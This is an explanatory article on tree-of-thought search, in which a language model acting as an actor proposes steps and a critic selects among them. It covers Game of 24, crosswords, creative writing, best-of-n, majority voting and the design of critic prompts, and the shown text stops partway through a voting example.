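# Tree-of-thought search with an actor and a critic: how language models vote among candidate plans

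## Sampling, search trees, and the roles of actor and critic

Tree-of-thought search is a way to get better answers from a language model. The model, as the *actor*, writes several possible next steps, a *critic* compares them, and the search continues only from the most promising. These *candidates* can be single steps, short plans or whole solutions. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) named the method. It combines the recent practice of sampling a language model many times with tree search, which dates from the 1950s.

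### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is then a product:

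$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

That random draw is why asking twice gives different answers. Suppose the most likely token had probability 0.99 at every position. A 100-token answer would then consist entirely of most likely tokens with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37. Once two answers differ in one token, everything after it depends on a different text. Answers vary more when the model's knowledge is less certain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at one question, although the prompt asked for a reply only if the model knew. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, removes the randomness in principle.

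*Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes ordinary left-to-right generation as irrevocable, because the model cannot revise a token once it has been sampled. The model can write "wait, that is wrong" and start over, but the wrong step stays in the text on which all later tokens depend.

In some problems, one wrong early step ruins the whole attempt. In the puzzle Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers, each used once, by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). An attempt that starts with 4 + 9 = 13 cannot succeed, because it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its solutions step by step, around 60% of the attempts could no longer succeed after the first equation.

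Since GPT-4 was released in 2023, developers have trained "reasoning models" that backtrack and check themselves as they write. That should help, and Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They sampled 64 long solutions to each of 60 competition problems, dropped the problems that a model always or never solved, and cut each solution off after its first step to see what answer that step alone would lead to. When that early answer was wrong, the full solution's accuracy was 40% lower on average. Difficulty could explain some of this, since a model is more likely to get both the first step and the final answer wrong on a hard problem, but the drop was still 33% among the easiest problems and 43% among the hardest.

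They then planted errors by taking a correct write-up, removing the stated answer, changing the number left in the reasoning by 1 or 10, and giving the result to the model as its own first step. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% in one small open model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in another. These figures probably overstate the everyday problem, because the planted text was close to a finished solution, unlike a typical opening. Liao and colleagues later built a benchmark of faulty first steps, on which eight open models lost at most 11.4%.

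*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry nearly all the risk of error in an answer, that the rest follow from grammar and context, and that models routinely correct themselves mid-answer. People sometimes conclude instead that left-to-right generation must fail on long answers, because they assume every token carries the same risk. If each token has a chance $e$ of being a fatal error, an answer of $n$ tokens avoids one with probability $(1-e)^n$, which goes to zero as answers get longer. With $e$ at 1% and 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.004%, and models plainly do better. If 10 key tokens each have a 5% error rate and the others are safe, the same 1,000-token answer avoids a fatal error with probability $0.95^{10}$, about 60%. This picture fits Game of 24 well, where the whole attempt depends on which two numbers are combined first. It also suggests putting extra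 effort into the few decisions in an answer rather than into each word.

An older result suggests that a separate judgment could help at those points. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would commit to a wrong answer and then justify it with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

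### Chain of thought, answer majority and best-of-n

*Chain-of-thought prompting*, introduced in 2022, asks a model to write its intermediate steps before the answer. When asked how many cars are in a lot that held 3 before 2 more arrived, the model writes "3 + 2 = 5, the answer is 5" instead of just "5". Each step is a *thought*, a stretch of text, such as an equation or a short plan, that moves the problem forward. Today's reasoning models write long chains without the prompt, but each chain is still a single sample, so its result depends partly on chance.

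*Answer majority* samples many chains of thought and returns the most frequent final answer, without using a critic. If five chains end in 5, 5, 6, 5 and 1, it returns 5. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method, which the literature mostly calls self-consistency. The paper's hypothesis was that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect chains tend to reach different answers. With forty samples per problem, Google's PaLM scored 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, up from 56.5% with greedy decoding.

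One side experiment weighted each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to that chain. This scored 74.1%, no better than plain counting. The model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong chains, so a chain's probability is a poor guide to whether it is correct, and picking out a correct chain requires some other signal.

Taking the majority answer has two limits. It needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays. It also fails whenever the actor's most common answer is wrong, which the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives as the reason to use a judge.

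*Best-of-n* does so. The actor writes $n$ full solutions, a critic scores them, and the top score wins. If five solutions end in 26, 18, 26, 26 and 18, and the right answer is 18, majority returns 26, while best-of-n returns 18 provided that the critic gives its highest score to one of the two good solutions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) writes the rule as

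$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} r(x, y)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are independent samples, and $r$ is the score. It follows from the rule that averages do not matter. Say the two good solutions score 0.9 and 0.1 and the three bad ones 0.8 each. The bad ones are better on average and best-of-n still returns a good one. Swap the 0.9 for a 0.7 and it fails.

Papers use the term "best-of-n" inconsistently. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) counts a majority vote among the possible scorers, which would make answer majority a kind of best-of-n. Keeping the term for cases where a critic chooses is more useful, because the two methods can then be compared on the same samples. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) makes this comparison with 32 samples per problem. It counts only problems with at least one right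 and one wrong sample, because the choice makes no difference on the others.

### Search trees

Answer majority and best-of-n both wait until every solution is complete. Tree search makes choices on the way.

A driver without a map wants to reach the station. Roads lead from home to the bridge, the mill and the market. From the bridge, roads go on to a farm and a quarry; from the mill, to the station and a church; from the market, to a park and a school. These places and roads form a *search tree*, in which home is the root, each place is a node and each road is a branch. *Breadth-first search* tries every place one road away before any place two roads away, so it visits the bridge, mill, market, farm, quarry and station, six places in all. *Depth-first search* follows one road to its end, then backs up to the last junction with an untried road, so it visits the bridge, farm, quarry, mill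 and station, five in all. Neither order is better in general. If the station were beyond the market, depth-first search would first go through the bridge and the mill and all their side roads.

*Pruning* means dropping a branch, so the search never explores anything below it. If the driver hears on the radio that the bridge is closed, depth-first search reaches the station at the second stop. If the report wrongly names the mill instead, the driver will skip the mill, visit everything else, and never reach the station. Pruning saves work in proportion to how much of the tree lies below the branch, and a mistake excludes that same part of the tree from the search.

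The savings matter because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A tree with $B$ branches at every node and depth $D$ has $B^D$ paths, so three roads at each of ten successive junctions give 59,049 routes.

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon applied this picture to the study of thinking. Their *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) describes problem solving, in its simplest aspect, as a search through a very large space of possible solutions. Their evidence was a program, the Logic Theorist, which they gave the first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. They estimated that the main brute-force alternative would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the program found in minutes. The program was faster because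 it used heuristics, rules of thumb for which possibilities to try. The three presented a more general program in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (1959).

In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Newell and Simon reduced search to a generator that produces possible solutions and a test that recognizes an actual solution. For hard problems, the test comes too late to guide the search. Checkmate is easy to recognize, but no one can generate only winning moves, so chess players and programs judge intermediate positions by what the lecture calls "approximate, and often erroneous, measures." The critic in tree-of-thought search likewise gives approximate, fallible judgments of partial solutions.

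In a search tree for a language model, the root is the problem and each branch is a thought. A chain of thought is a single path through the tree. Majority voting over answers and best-of-n both use many paths that separate at the root and are compared only at the end.

### Actor and critic

The terms "actor" and "critic" come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The actor chooses actions, and the critic learns to estimate how well things will go from a given situation. After each action, the algorithm adds the reward it just received to the critic's estimate for the new situation and compares the sum with the critic's estimate for the old one. If the sum is higher, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to take that action again, and if it is lower, less likely. The algorithm also uses this comparison to correct the critic. In *On Actor-Critic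 Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis prove convergence results for algorithms of this sort in which the actor changes more slowly than the critic, so that the critic's estimates can keep up.

Tree-of-thought search keeps this division of labour but involves no learning. The actor is a call to a language model with a prompt such as "propose the next equation." The critic is a second call, prompted to evaluate whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. The search uses its evaluation only to choose which branches to keep. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for rewards in general in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*. In search, a reward guides the work on one problem and is then discarded, while in reinforcement learning it permanently changes the model's weights. Developers can later train a model on the solutions that a search finds, but that is a separate process.

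Two other kinds of judge can sit in the critic's place, and the literature often lumps all three together as "verifiers" or "evaluators."

A *sound checker* is a program that never accepts a wrong candidate. For a finished Game of 24 answer, a few lines of code can evaluate the equation and confirm that it uses each number once, whereas a critic can misjudge the same equation. Some programs that judge candidates are not sound. The chess computer Deep Blue used hand-written rules to estimate the value of positions, and a suite of software tests will pass a faulty program if no test touches the fault. Many tasks have no sound checker. Nobody can write one to judge whether a passage reads coherently, which is one of the tasks on which Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 vote.

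The other is a *trained reward model*, a network trained on examples to give a numerical score to an answer or a single step. It can take the critic's place in best-of-n. Building one requires training data, and a model trained on mathematics may be of little use for travel plans, whereas a critic can move to a new task with a new prompt. Once built, though, a reward model takes far less computation to run than a critic that reasons in words before its verdict. Liao and colleagues used one to score the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions and finished only the best 16. They estimated that each score took roughly as much computation as generating a single token, and the procedure cut total computation by up to 70% without loss of accuracy.

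A reward model isn't guaranteed to be sound either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that when the reward model is flawed, a larger $n$ may do harm, because more samples give more chances to hit an answer that scores well for the wrong reasons. The argument doesn't require the scorer to have been trained for scoring, so it applies equally to a critic.

The critic may be a different model from the actor or the same model under another prompt, so calling it "a second model" can mislead. In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 filled both roles. Even then, calling the critic differs from letting the actor keep writing, because the critic gets a fresh prompt and has no half-written answer of its own to continue. The critic may well catch a mistake that came from an unlucky sample, but it is likely to miss one that came from something GPT-4 has wrong about the subject, since the critic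 has it wrong too.

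## The Tree of Thoughts algorithm, step by step

To set up tree-of-thought search for a task, a developer has to decide how much text makes up one thought, how the actor writes candidates, how the critic judges them, and in what order the search explores the tree. Yao and colleagues treat these as separate choices, so a developer can change one without changing the others. They used a different combination for each of their three test tasks: Game of 24, creative writing and small crosswords.

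### The four choices

A thought needs to be small enough for the actor to write several good, varied ones, and big enough for the critic to tell whether it helps. The critic can't judge a plan from a single token, and the actor would struggle to write even one coherent book. In the crosswords a thought is one word, in Game of 24 it is one equation, and in creative writing it is a short plan for a whole passage.

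The actor can generate its candidates in separate calls or all in one. Separate calls run the same prompt $k$ times, each without the other answers in context. This suits long thoughts such as plans, which rarely come out the same twice. For short thoughts, it wastes calls on duplicates. If the actor generates a particular equation 60% of the time, five separate calls will produce it three times on average. For equations and crossword words, the method therefore uses a "propose prompt" to generate a list of possible next steps in a single reply. The actor generates each step with the earlier ones in context, so it rarely repeats itself.

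With a *value prompt*, the critic sees one candidate and rates it from 1 to 10 or gives it a label such as sure, maybe or impossible. With a *vote prompt*, it sees all the candidates and picks the best. Yao and colleagues used votes where a candidate is hard to rate by itself, as when judging the coherence of a passage. The program can send either prompt several times and add up the replies. The verdicts only have to be "approximately helpful", because the search uses them just to choose which candidates to explore.

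That leaves the order of exploration, where the method borrows breadth-first and depth-first search and uses the critic to prune both.

### The breadth-first version

A *state* is the problem plus the thoughts written so far. The breadth-first version has three parameters: the number of candidates the actor writes from each state ($k$), the number of states kept after each round (the breadth limit, $b$), and the number of rounds ($T$).

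1. Start with one state, the bare problem.
2. For every surviving state, ask the actor for $k$ candidate next thoughts. Each candidate, added to the state it extends, makes a new state.
3. Ask the critic to judge all the new states.
4. Keep the $b$ states with the best verdicts and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $T$ rounds.
6. Take the best surviving state and ask the actor to write the final answer from it.

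In symbols, let $N_t$ be the set of new states in round $t$, and let $\mathrm{rank}_t(s)$ be the place of state $s$ in the critic's ordering, with 1 for the best verdict. The survivors are

$$S_t = \{\, s \in N_t : \mathrm{rank}_t(s) \le b \,\}$$

The breadth limit reduces the number of states the critic has to evaluate. With $k = 8$, $b = 5$ and $T = 3$, the critic evaluates 8 states in the first round and 40 in each of the next two, for a total of 88. The full tree would have 8 + 64 + 512 = 584. As with any pruning, the search cannot recover if the critic ranks the only good candidate below fifth. An ordinary chain of thought is the special case $k = b = 1$, where the critic has only one candidate at each step.

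### The depth-first version

The depth-first version uses a threshold $v_{th}$ instead of a breadth limit and abandons any branch whose score is at or below it.

1. If the current state already has all its thoughts, record it as an output and go back to the state before it.
2. Otherwise, ask the actor for $k$ candidates and sort them, most promising first.
3. Ask the critic to judge the top candidate. If the verdict is at or below $v_{th}$, prune that candidate and try the next one on the list.
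4. If the verdict is above $v_{th}$, move to the new state and start again from step 1.
5. When the list runs out, back up to the previous state and carry on with its list.

Breadth-first search keeps the states that look best relative to the others, so some always survive, even when every candidate is hopeless. Depth-first search instead drops any state that looks bad in absolute terms. It can therefore reject every candidate in a list and backtrack, which makes its running time harder to predict.

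Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for the crosswords, which have five clues across and five down on a five-by-five board. From each board, the actor proposes words for the open clues five times, giving its confidence in each word, and the program merges the replies into one sorted list. For example, the search might write MOTOR in the second row and then TASKS in the first. The first column then begins with TM, and its clue is "To heap". No English word fits, so the critic labels that clue impossible. The search then returns to the board with only MOTOR and tries the next word on its list.

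The search prunes a board if the critic labels any remaining clue "impossible", so the chance of wrongly pruning a good board grows with the number of open clues. If the critic wrongly rejected one good clue in twenty, independently each time, a correct board with eight open clues would survive only about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$).

### Creative writing in twenty calls

In the creative-writing task, the input is four random sentences, and the output should be a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with a different one of those sentences. The tree has two rounds, with $k = 5$ and $b = 1$.

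Calls 1 to 5 send the actor the same prompt, which contains the four sentences and a request for a short plan. The plans differ because GPT-4 samples them at a temperature of 0.7.

Calls 6 to 10 go to the critic, which is also GPT-4. Each contains the task and all five plans, and asks the critic to analyse the choices and conclude which is most promising. Suppose the five replies name plans 2, 4, 2, 2 and 1. Plan 2 wins with three votes, and the search drops the other four plans without ever writing a passage from them. (A split of two, two and one would be a tie, and the algorithm as published has no rule for ties.)

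In calls 11 to 15, the actor writes five full passages from plan 2, one per call. In calls 16 to 20, the critic compares all five passages and casts five more votes, one per call. The passage with the most votes is the output.

The second half of this procedure is best-of-n with $n = 5$ and a critic that votes. Only the first half is tree search, in the sense that the critic chooses a plan partway through, before any passage is written.

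Yao and colleagues ran it on 100 inputs and had GPT-4 score each passage's coherence from 1 to 10, averaging five scores. The tree's passages averaged 7.56, against 6.93 for chain of thought, which writes a single plan and then a passage, and 6.19 for passages written directly. GPT-4 was grading its own writing, so the human comparison is more useful. Some of the paper's authors read 100 pairs of passages from the tree and chain of thought without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain of thought's in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent. If the two methods were equal, a split as uneven as 41 to 21 would occur less than 2% of the time.

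In the same experiment, GPT-4 also wrote passages directly and revised each one up to five times. These passages scored 7.67 on average, slightly above the tree's average. Revising the tree's passages raised their average to 7.91. By GPT-4's own scores, revising one draft did as well as the tree's twenty calls, but human readers never compared the two.

### One Game of 24 puzzle

For Game of 24, each thought is one equation, so the search takes $T = 3$ steps. The actor uses the propose prompt, and the critic evaluates each new state three times, labeling it sure, maybe or impossible each time. The search keeps the best $b = 5$ states at each step.

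With 4, 9, 10 and 13 again, there are 30 possible first equations if the player always subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Only four of them (13 − 9, 10 − 4, 13 − 10 and 9 + 10) can still lead to 24. Suppose the actor lists six equations, and the program gives 10 points for each "sure", 1 for each "maybe" and 0 for each "impossible". The labels and points below are illustrative, but the last column is exact.

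| First equation | Numbers left | Critic's three labels | Points | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 30 | yes: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, sure, maybe | 21 | yes: (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | sure, maybe, maybe | 12 | yes: (9 − 3) × 4 |
| 9 + 13 = 22 | 4, 10, 22 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | no |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 | no |
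| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | no |

The critic reaches these labels by writing out a few trial calculations. For 4, 4 and 10 it may try 4 + 4 + 10 = 18, then (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, and answer "sure". For 10, 13 and 13 it may find 36 and 39, decide that the numbers are too big, and answer "impossible". The label "maybe" covers any state that a few trials cannot settle. For 4, 10 and 22 the critic finds 36, 28 and 16, which lie on both sides of 24, so "maybe" is a fair answer even though no combination works.

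With $b = 5$, the search drops only 4 + 9 = 13. The two dead ends that survive do little harm, because the next round is much easier to judge. From 4, 4 and 10 the actor can propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. From 9 + 13 = 22 it might propose 22 − 10 = 12, which leaves 4 and 12. Two numbers have only six possible results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so the critic can check them all. It finds 4 × 6 = 24 for the first pair and no way to make 24 from the second. The good first equations all lead to the pair 4 and 6, so several of the five surviving states may now be duplicates reached by different routes. In the third round the actor writes 4 × 6 = 24, and a final call combines the steps into (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

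The search is hardest in the first round, when the critic has the least information, and the breadth limit $b$ matters most there. The critic has to rank a solvable state first if $b = 1$, but only in the top five if $b = 5$.

### Results on Game of 24

The puzzles came from a website that ranks 1,362 of them by how long people take to solve them. Yao and colleagues tested on numbers 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard but far from the hardest. According to a dataset card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, people solve puzzles of about that rank 80–90% of the time, typically in 10 to 15 seconds.

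| Method (GPT-4, May 2023) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, average of 100 samples | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought, average of 100 samples | 4.0% |
| Answer majority over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer with up to 10 revisions and feedback on correctness | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers, oracle | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought, oracle | 49% |
| Tree search, $b = 1$ | 45% |
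| Tree search, $b = 5$ | 74% |

"Oracle" means that a puzzle counts as solved if any of the 100 samples is right. This score, pass@100, is the highest that any critic choosing among those samples could reach, and the tree beat it by 25 points. The tree must therefore do more than choose well among solutions that GPT-4 would have written anyway, and it does, because each choice also changes what the actor writes next.

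The oracle figures also show that GPT-4's failures were spread unevenly across puzzles. If every puzzle had the same 4% chance of success per chain, 100 chains would include a correct one about 98% of the time ($1 - 0.96^{100}$), but they did so 49% of the time. On about half of the puzzles, GPT-4 almost never wrote a correct chain, so sampling more chains would have been a slow way to find one.

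Yao and colleagues tested whether the actor or the critic mattered more by swapping in GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model that needed three examples in the propose prompt instead of one. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the tree solved 19% of games, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5 using chain of thought. GPT-4 in both roles solved 74%. Replacing only the critic with GPT-3.5 lowered this to 64%, and replacing only the actor lowered it to 31%. Yao and colleagues conclude that writing the thoughts is the bottleneck in this game, which makes sense because a critic can't keep a good equation that the actor never lists. This may not hold for tasks where good candidates are easy to write but hard to recognize.

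The weaker model, GPT-3.5, did better on creative writing. With Tree of Thoughts it scored 6.62, higher than GPT-4 writing directly and slightly lower than GPT-4 writing from a plan.

### Crosswords, and what happens without the parts

The crossword test used 20 games and allowed the search 100 steps in each. If the search had found no finished board by then, it returned the deepest board it had reached. Yao and colleagues also ran versions of the search with one part removed.

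| Version | Letters right | Words right | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree search, best board it visited (oracle) | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The tree search solved 4 of the 20 games, or 20%. It visited the correct board in 7 games but returned a different board in 3 of them.

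The critic partly caused the low number. It sometimes labelled a word impossible on a board that was already complete and correct, and pruned that board. Small crosswords rely on rare and obsolete words, some of which GPT-4 didn't recognize. For example, it treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda".

Without pruning, the search did worse on every measure. It did reach the correct board in 4 games, although its output rule returned that board in only one of them, and the pruning version failed to solve 3 of those 4 games within 100 steps. So the critic's verdicts saved enough steps to help overall but ruled out some solutions. If the critic's vocabulary had included the words in those solutions, the search could have saved the steps without losing the solutions.

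The test without backtracking is harder to interpret because it changed two things at once. The search could overwrite earlier words but never return to an earlier board, and it stopped after 20 steps instead of 100. *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, a 2026 paper on a different search method, reports that a Tree of Thoughts search that kept backtracking but stopped after 20 steps got 39.5% of words right and solved one game in 20. This suggests that about half of the drop from 60% to 20% of words came from the shorter run and half from losing backtracking.

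### Easy tasks and the cost

Tree of Thoughts added little on tasks that GPT-4 already did well. Yao and colleagues tested it on 100 school word problems from GSM8K and 100 questions from StrategyQA, which have yes-or-no answers that depend on several facts. They used the same procedure as for creative writing, in which GPT-4 proposed five strategies, voted for the best, wrote five solutions based on it, and voted again. Accuracy rose from 86% with a chain of thought to 90% on GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. Both gains are within the noise for samples of 100 questions. Yao and colleagues also note that StrategyQA mostly tests knowledge, which search does not supply.

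With its extra calls, Tree of Thoughts generally generates 5 to 100 times as many tokens as a chain of thought, according to Yao and colleagues. A creative passage cost $0.32 with the tree and $0.07 without it. A Game of 24 puzzle cost $0.74, against $0.47 for 100 chains of thought and $0.13 for 100 direct answers. Because a checker can reliably find a correct Game of 24 answer among the 100 chains, they are a real alternative, and each solved puzzle costs about a dollar either way. The tree is worth the extra money for the puzzles that the chains never solve.

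The tree's token count doesn't quite match its stated cost. The appendix gives 5,500 generated tokens per puzzle, which would cost about $0.37 at the prices implied by the other rows, half the stated amount. The token count is probably too low, since *Caterpillar of Thoughts* used GPT-4 on the same 100 puzzles and describes 15,300 tokens per puzzle as a reduction from what the tree uses.

The search also makes many calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that it visits about 70 nodes per puzzle and makes four calls for each, or 280 calls. This estimate is a little high because one propose call produces several nodes. The search makes one propose call in the first round and five in each of the other two, or 11 in total. It also makes three value calls for each of the 70 nodes, or 210, which brings the total to about 220.

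Later work has cut this down. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* extends one earlier state at a time, favouring those the critic rates highly. It can stop as soon as a solution appears, whereas the breadth-first tree has to work through each layer. With GPT-4, it solved 81% of the puzzles in at least one of two runs. *Tree-of-Experience* (2026) adds stored lessons from earlier puzzles to the tree, which raised its accuracy from 64.9% to 85.3% and cut the calls per puzzle from 51.7 to 11.

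### Reasoning models on the same game

The 2023 results describe what an outside search could add to GPT-4. Reasoning models backtrack within a single answer, so the comparison has changed.

*PEA* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on the 100 hardest puzzles in the Tree of Thoughts dataset, and it solved 60 using only a chain of thought. That is far above GPT-4's 4% in 2023, and above the 49% GPT-4 reached with 100 tries. It is still below the original tree search's 74%, which was on a different, probably easier, set of 100. In the same paper, every model tested solved all the puzzles when it wrote a program to try every expression. There are only 3,888 possible sequences of three equations, even counting subtraction and division in both orders, so a program can try them all without any judgment.

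Other tests from 2025 used different puzzles and got mixed results. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), o1 solved 73% of an easier set and 27% of a harder one. A March 2025 update found that three newer reasoning models did not do much better. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) tested three models in June 2025 without letting them write code. From the easier set to the harder one, accuracy fell from 86% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 85% to 22% for OpenAI's o3, and from 62% to 32% for DeepSeek R1.

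The most common mistake in those tests was declaring a puzzle unsolvable, though every puzzle had a solution. This resembles a critic pruning the whole tree at the root. The test may have made the mistake more common, because Rahman and Mishra gave the models 25 puzzles in one message, and a model that had called one puzzle unsolvable became more likely to say the same of later ones. The harder set was also small, and three of its 25 puzzles appeared twice.

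By the middle of 2026, the puzzles had become easy for the leading models. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash five kinds of puzzle, including making 24 from four numbers. The models answered in one turn, without tools, at low or medium reasoning effort. Between 98.0% and 99.9% of their answers were valid, depending on the model and the setting. The paper gives no separate rate for the make-24 puzzles, but they were 20 of the 100 main puzzles, so even if every invalid answer had been to one of them, at least 90% of the make-24 answers would have been right. The true rate is probably much higher, because all three models spent the fewest reasoning tokens, relative to their usual amount, on these puzzles. People found them the hardest of the five kinds.

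These puzzles were probably somewhat easier than the ones from 2023, since each had between three and eight solutions. The puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 would not have qualified because it has only two, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) and (9 + 10 − 13) × 4.

Two other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. *MIRAGE* reports 99.2% on Game of 24 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model, using a selector that chooses the angle from which the model approaches each problem. It needed an average of 1.13 angles per puzzle, so one attempt was usually enough. This result comes from one run on a different set of puzzles. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 76% in Rahman and Mishra's test, so the choice of puzzles and the prompt clearly matter a great deal. *TSLM* trains a model on complete search trees written out as text, including failed branches, so that it learns to branch within one answer. The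 model reached 100% on Game of 24, compared with 17% for the baseline.

With four numbers, then, a current model no longer needs a separate program to manage the search. Countdown generalizes the 24 game to more numbers and a varying target. In *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025) found that language models still did very badly on Countdown, unlike on the 24 game.

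## Scoring, voting and comparing in pairs

Leading models now solve most four-number puzzles on the first attempt, so a critic is more useful on harder problems, where the actor is right only some of the time. How well the critic chooses depends partly on whether the program asks it to score each candidate alone, vote for one after reading them all, or compare them two at a time.

### Scoring each candidate alone

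In a value prompt, the critic gives a candidate $s$ a score $V(s)$. Since the prompt contains only $s$, adding or removing other candidates can't change the score, and the program can score all the candidates in parallel.

For some tasks, scoring each candidate alone can never be enough. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, give the example of picking the median. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but the median of 2, 5 and 1 is 2. A critic that scores each number alone gives 2 and 5 the same scores both times, so it ranks them in the same order and gets at least one case wrong. In most problems, though, a perfect critic could judge each candidate alone. A proof, for example, is valid or invalid whatever the other candidates contain.

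In practice, critics give many candidates the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Answers almost always tied for the top score, so the program selecting the best one often had to pick at random. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect choices would have achieved.

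Scoring each answer five times and averaging removes most of these ties. On 500 of the prompts, it cut the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so GPT-5 must have been unable to tell many of the tied answers apart by scoring each one on its own.

### One vote across all the candidates

Yao and colleagues write the verdict of a vote prompt as an indicator, where $s^*$ is the candidate that the critic names:

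$$V(s) = \mathbb{1}[s = s^*]$$

The right-hand side is 1 if $s$ is the chosen candidate and 0 otherwise. If the critic chooses the third of four candidates, the verdicts are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The second-best candidate gets 0, the same as the worst.

With $m$ votes, where $s^*_j$ is the choice in vote $j$, the count for each candidate is

$$C(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[s = s^*_j]$$

The candidate with the most votes wins, even if it has fewer than half of them. Suppose five votes among candidates A, B, C and D go to B, D, B, A and D. The counts are 1, 2, 0 and 2, so B and D tie. The program can pick one at random, take whichever comes first in the list, or send another vote prompt containing only B and D. Taking the first is the easiest to code, but it favours early positions in the list.

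Votes work best when the search keeps only one candidate, as it did in the creative-writing task. If the breadth limit is 5 and all five votes go to the same two candidates, the search has to fill the other three places with candidates that got no votes, and the tally gives it no basis for choosing among them. Scores rank every candidate, so they suit a wider search better.

### Counting answers or reading the reasoning

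People often confuse critic voting with answer majority, which also counts votes. In answer majority, each of the actor's solutions counts as a vote for its final answer, and nobody checks the steps. A critic reads the solutions before voting.

Suppose a problem asks for the original price of a shirt that costs $80 after a 20% discount. Three of ten candidates correctly compute 80 / 0.8 = $100, and the other seven add 20% to the sale price and get 80 × 1.2 = $96. Answer majority returns $96 by seven votes to three, and sampling more candidates from the same actor would only make that result more certain. A critic that reads the solutions can check that 20% off $96 leaves $76.80 and 20% off $100 leaves $80, and one vote from a critic that makes this check is enough to return the right answer.

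The way the program counts votes can still produce the wrong answer. Suppose solutions 3, 6 and 8 correctly give $100, solution 1 gives $96, and five votes go to 3, 6, 8, 1 and 1. If the program counts votes by solution, solution 1 wins with two votes and the output is $96. If it counts them by answer, $100 wins three to two. So the program should count by answer when answers can match exactly. This doesn't work for plans and essays, so two equally good plans can split the vote.

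Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, sampled 200 solutions from Gemini 1.5 Pro to a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The problem asks how many triples of nonnegative integers $(a, b, c)$ add up to 300 and satisfy a second, longer equation. The correct answer is 601. Only one of the 200 solutions reached it, while 124 gave the answer 1, a more lopsided split than in the shirt example.

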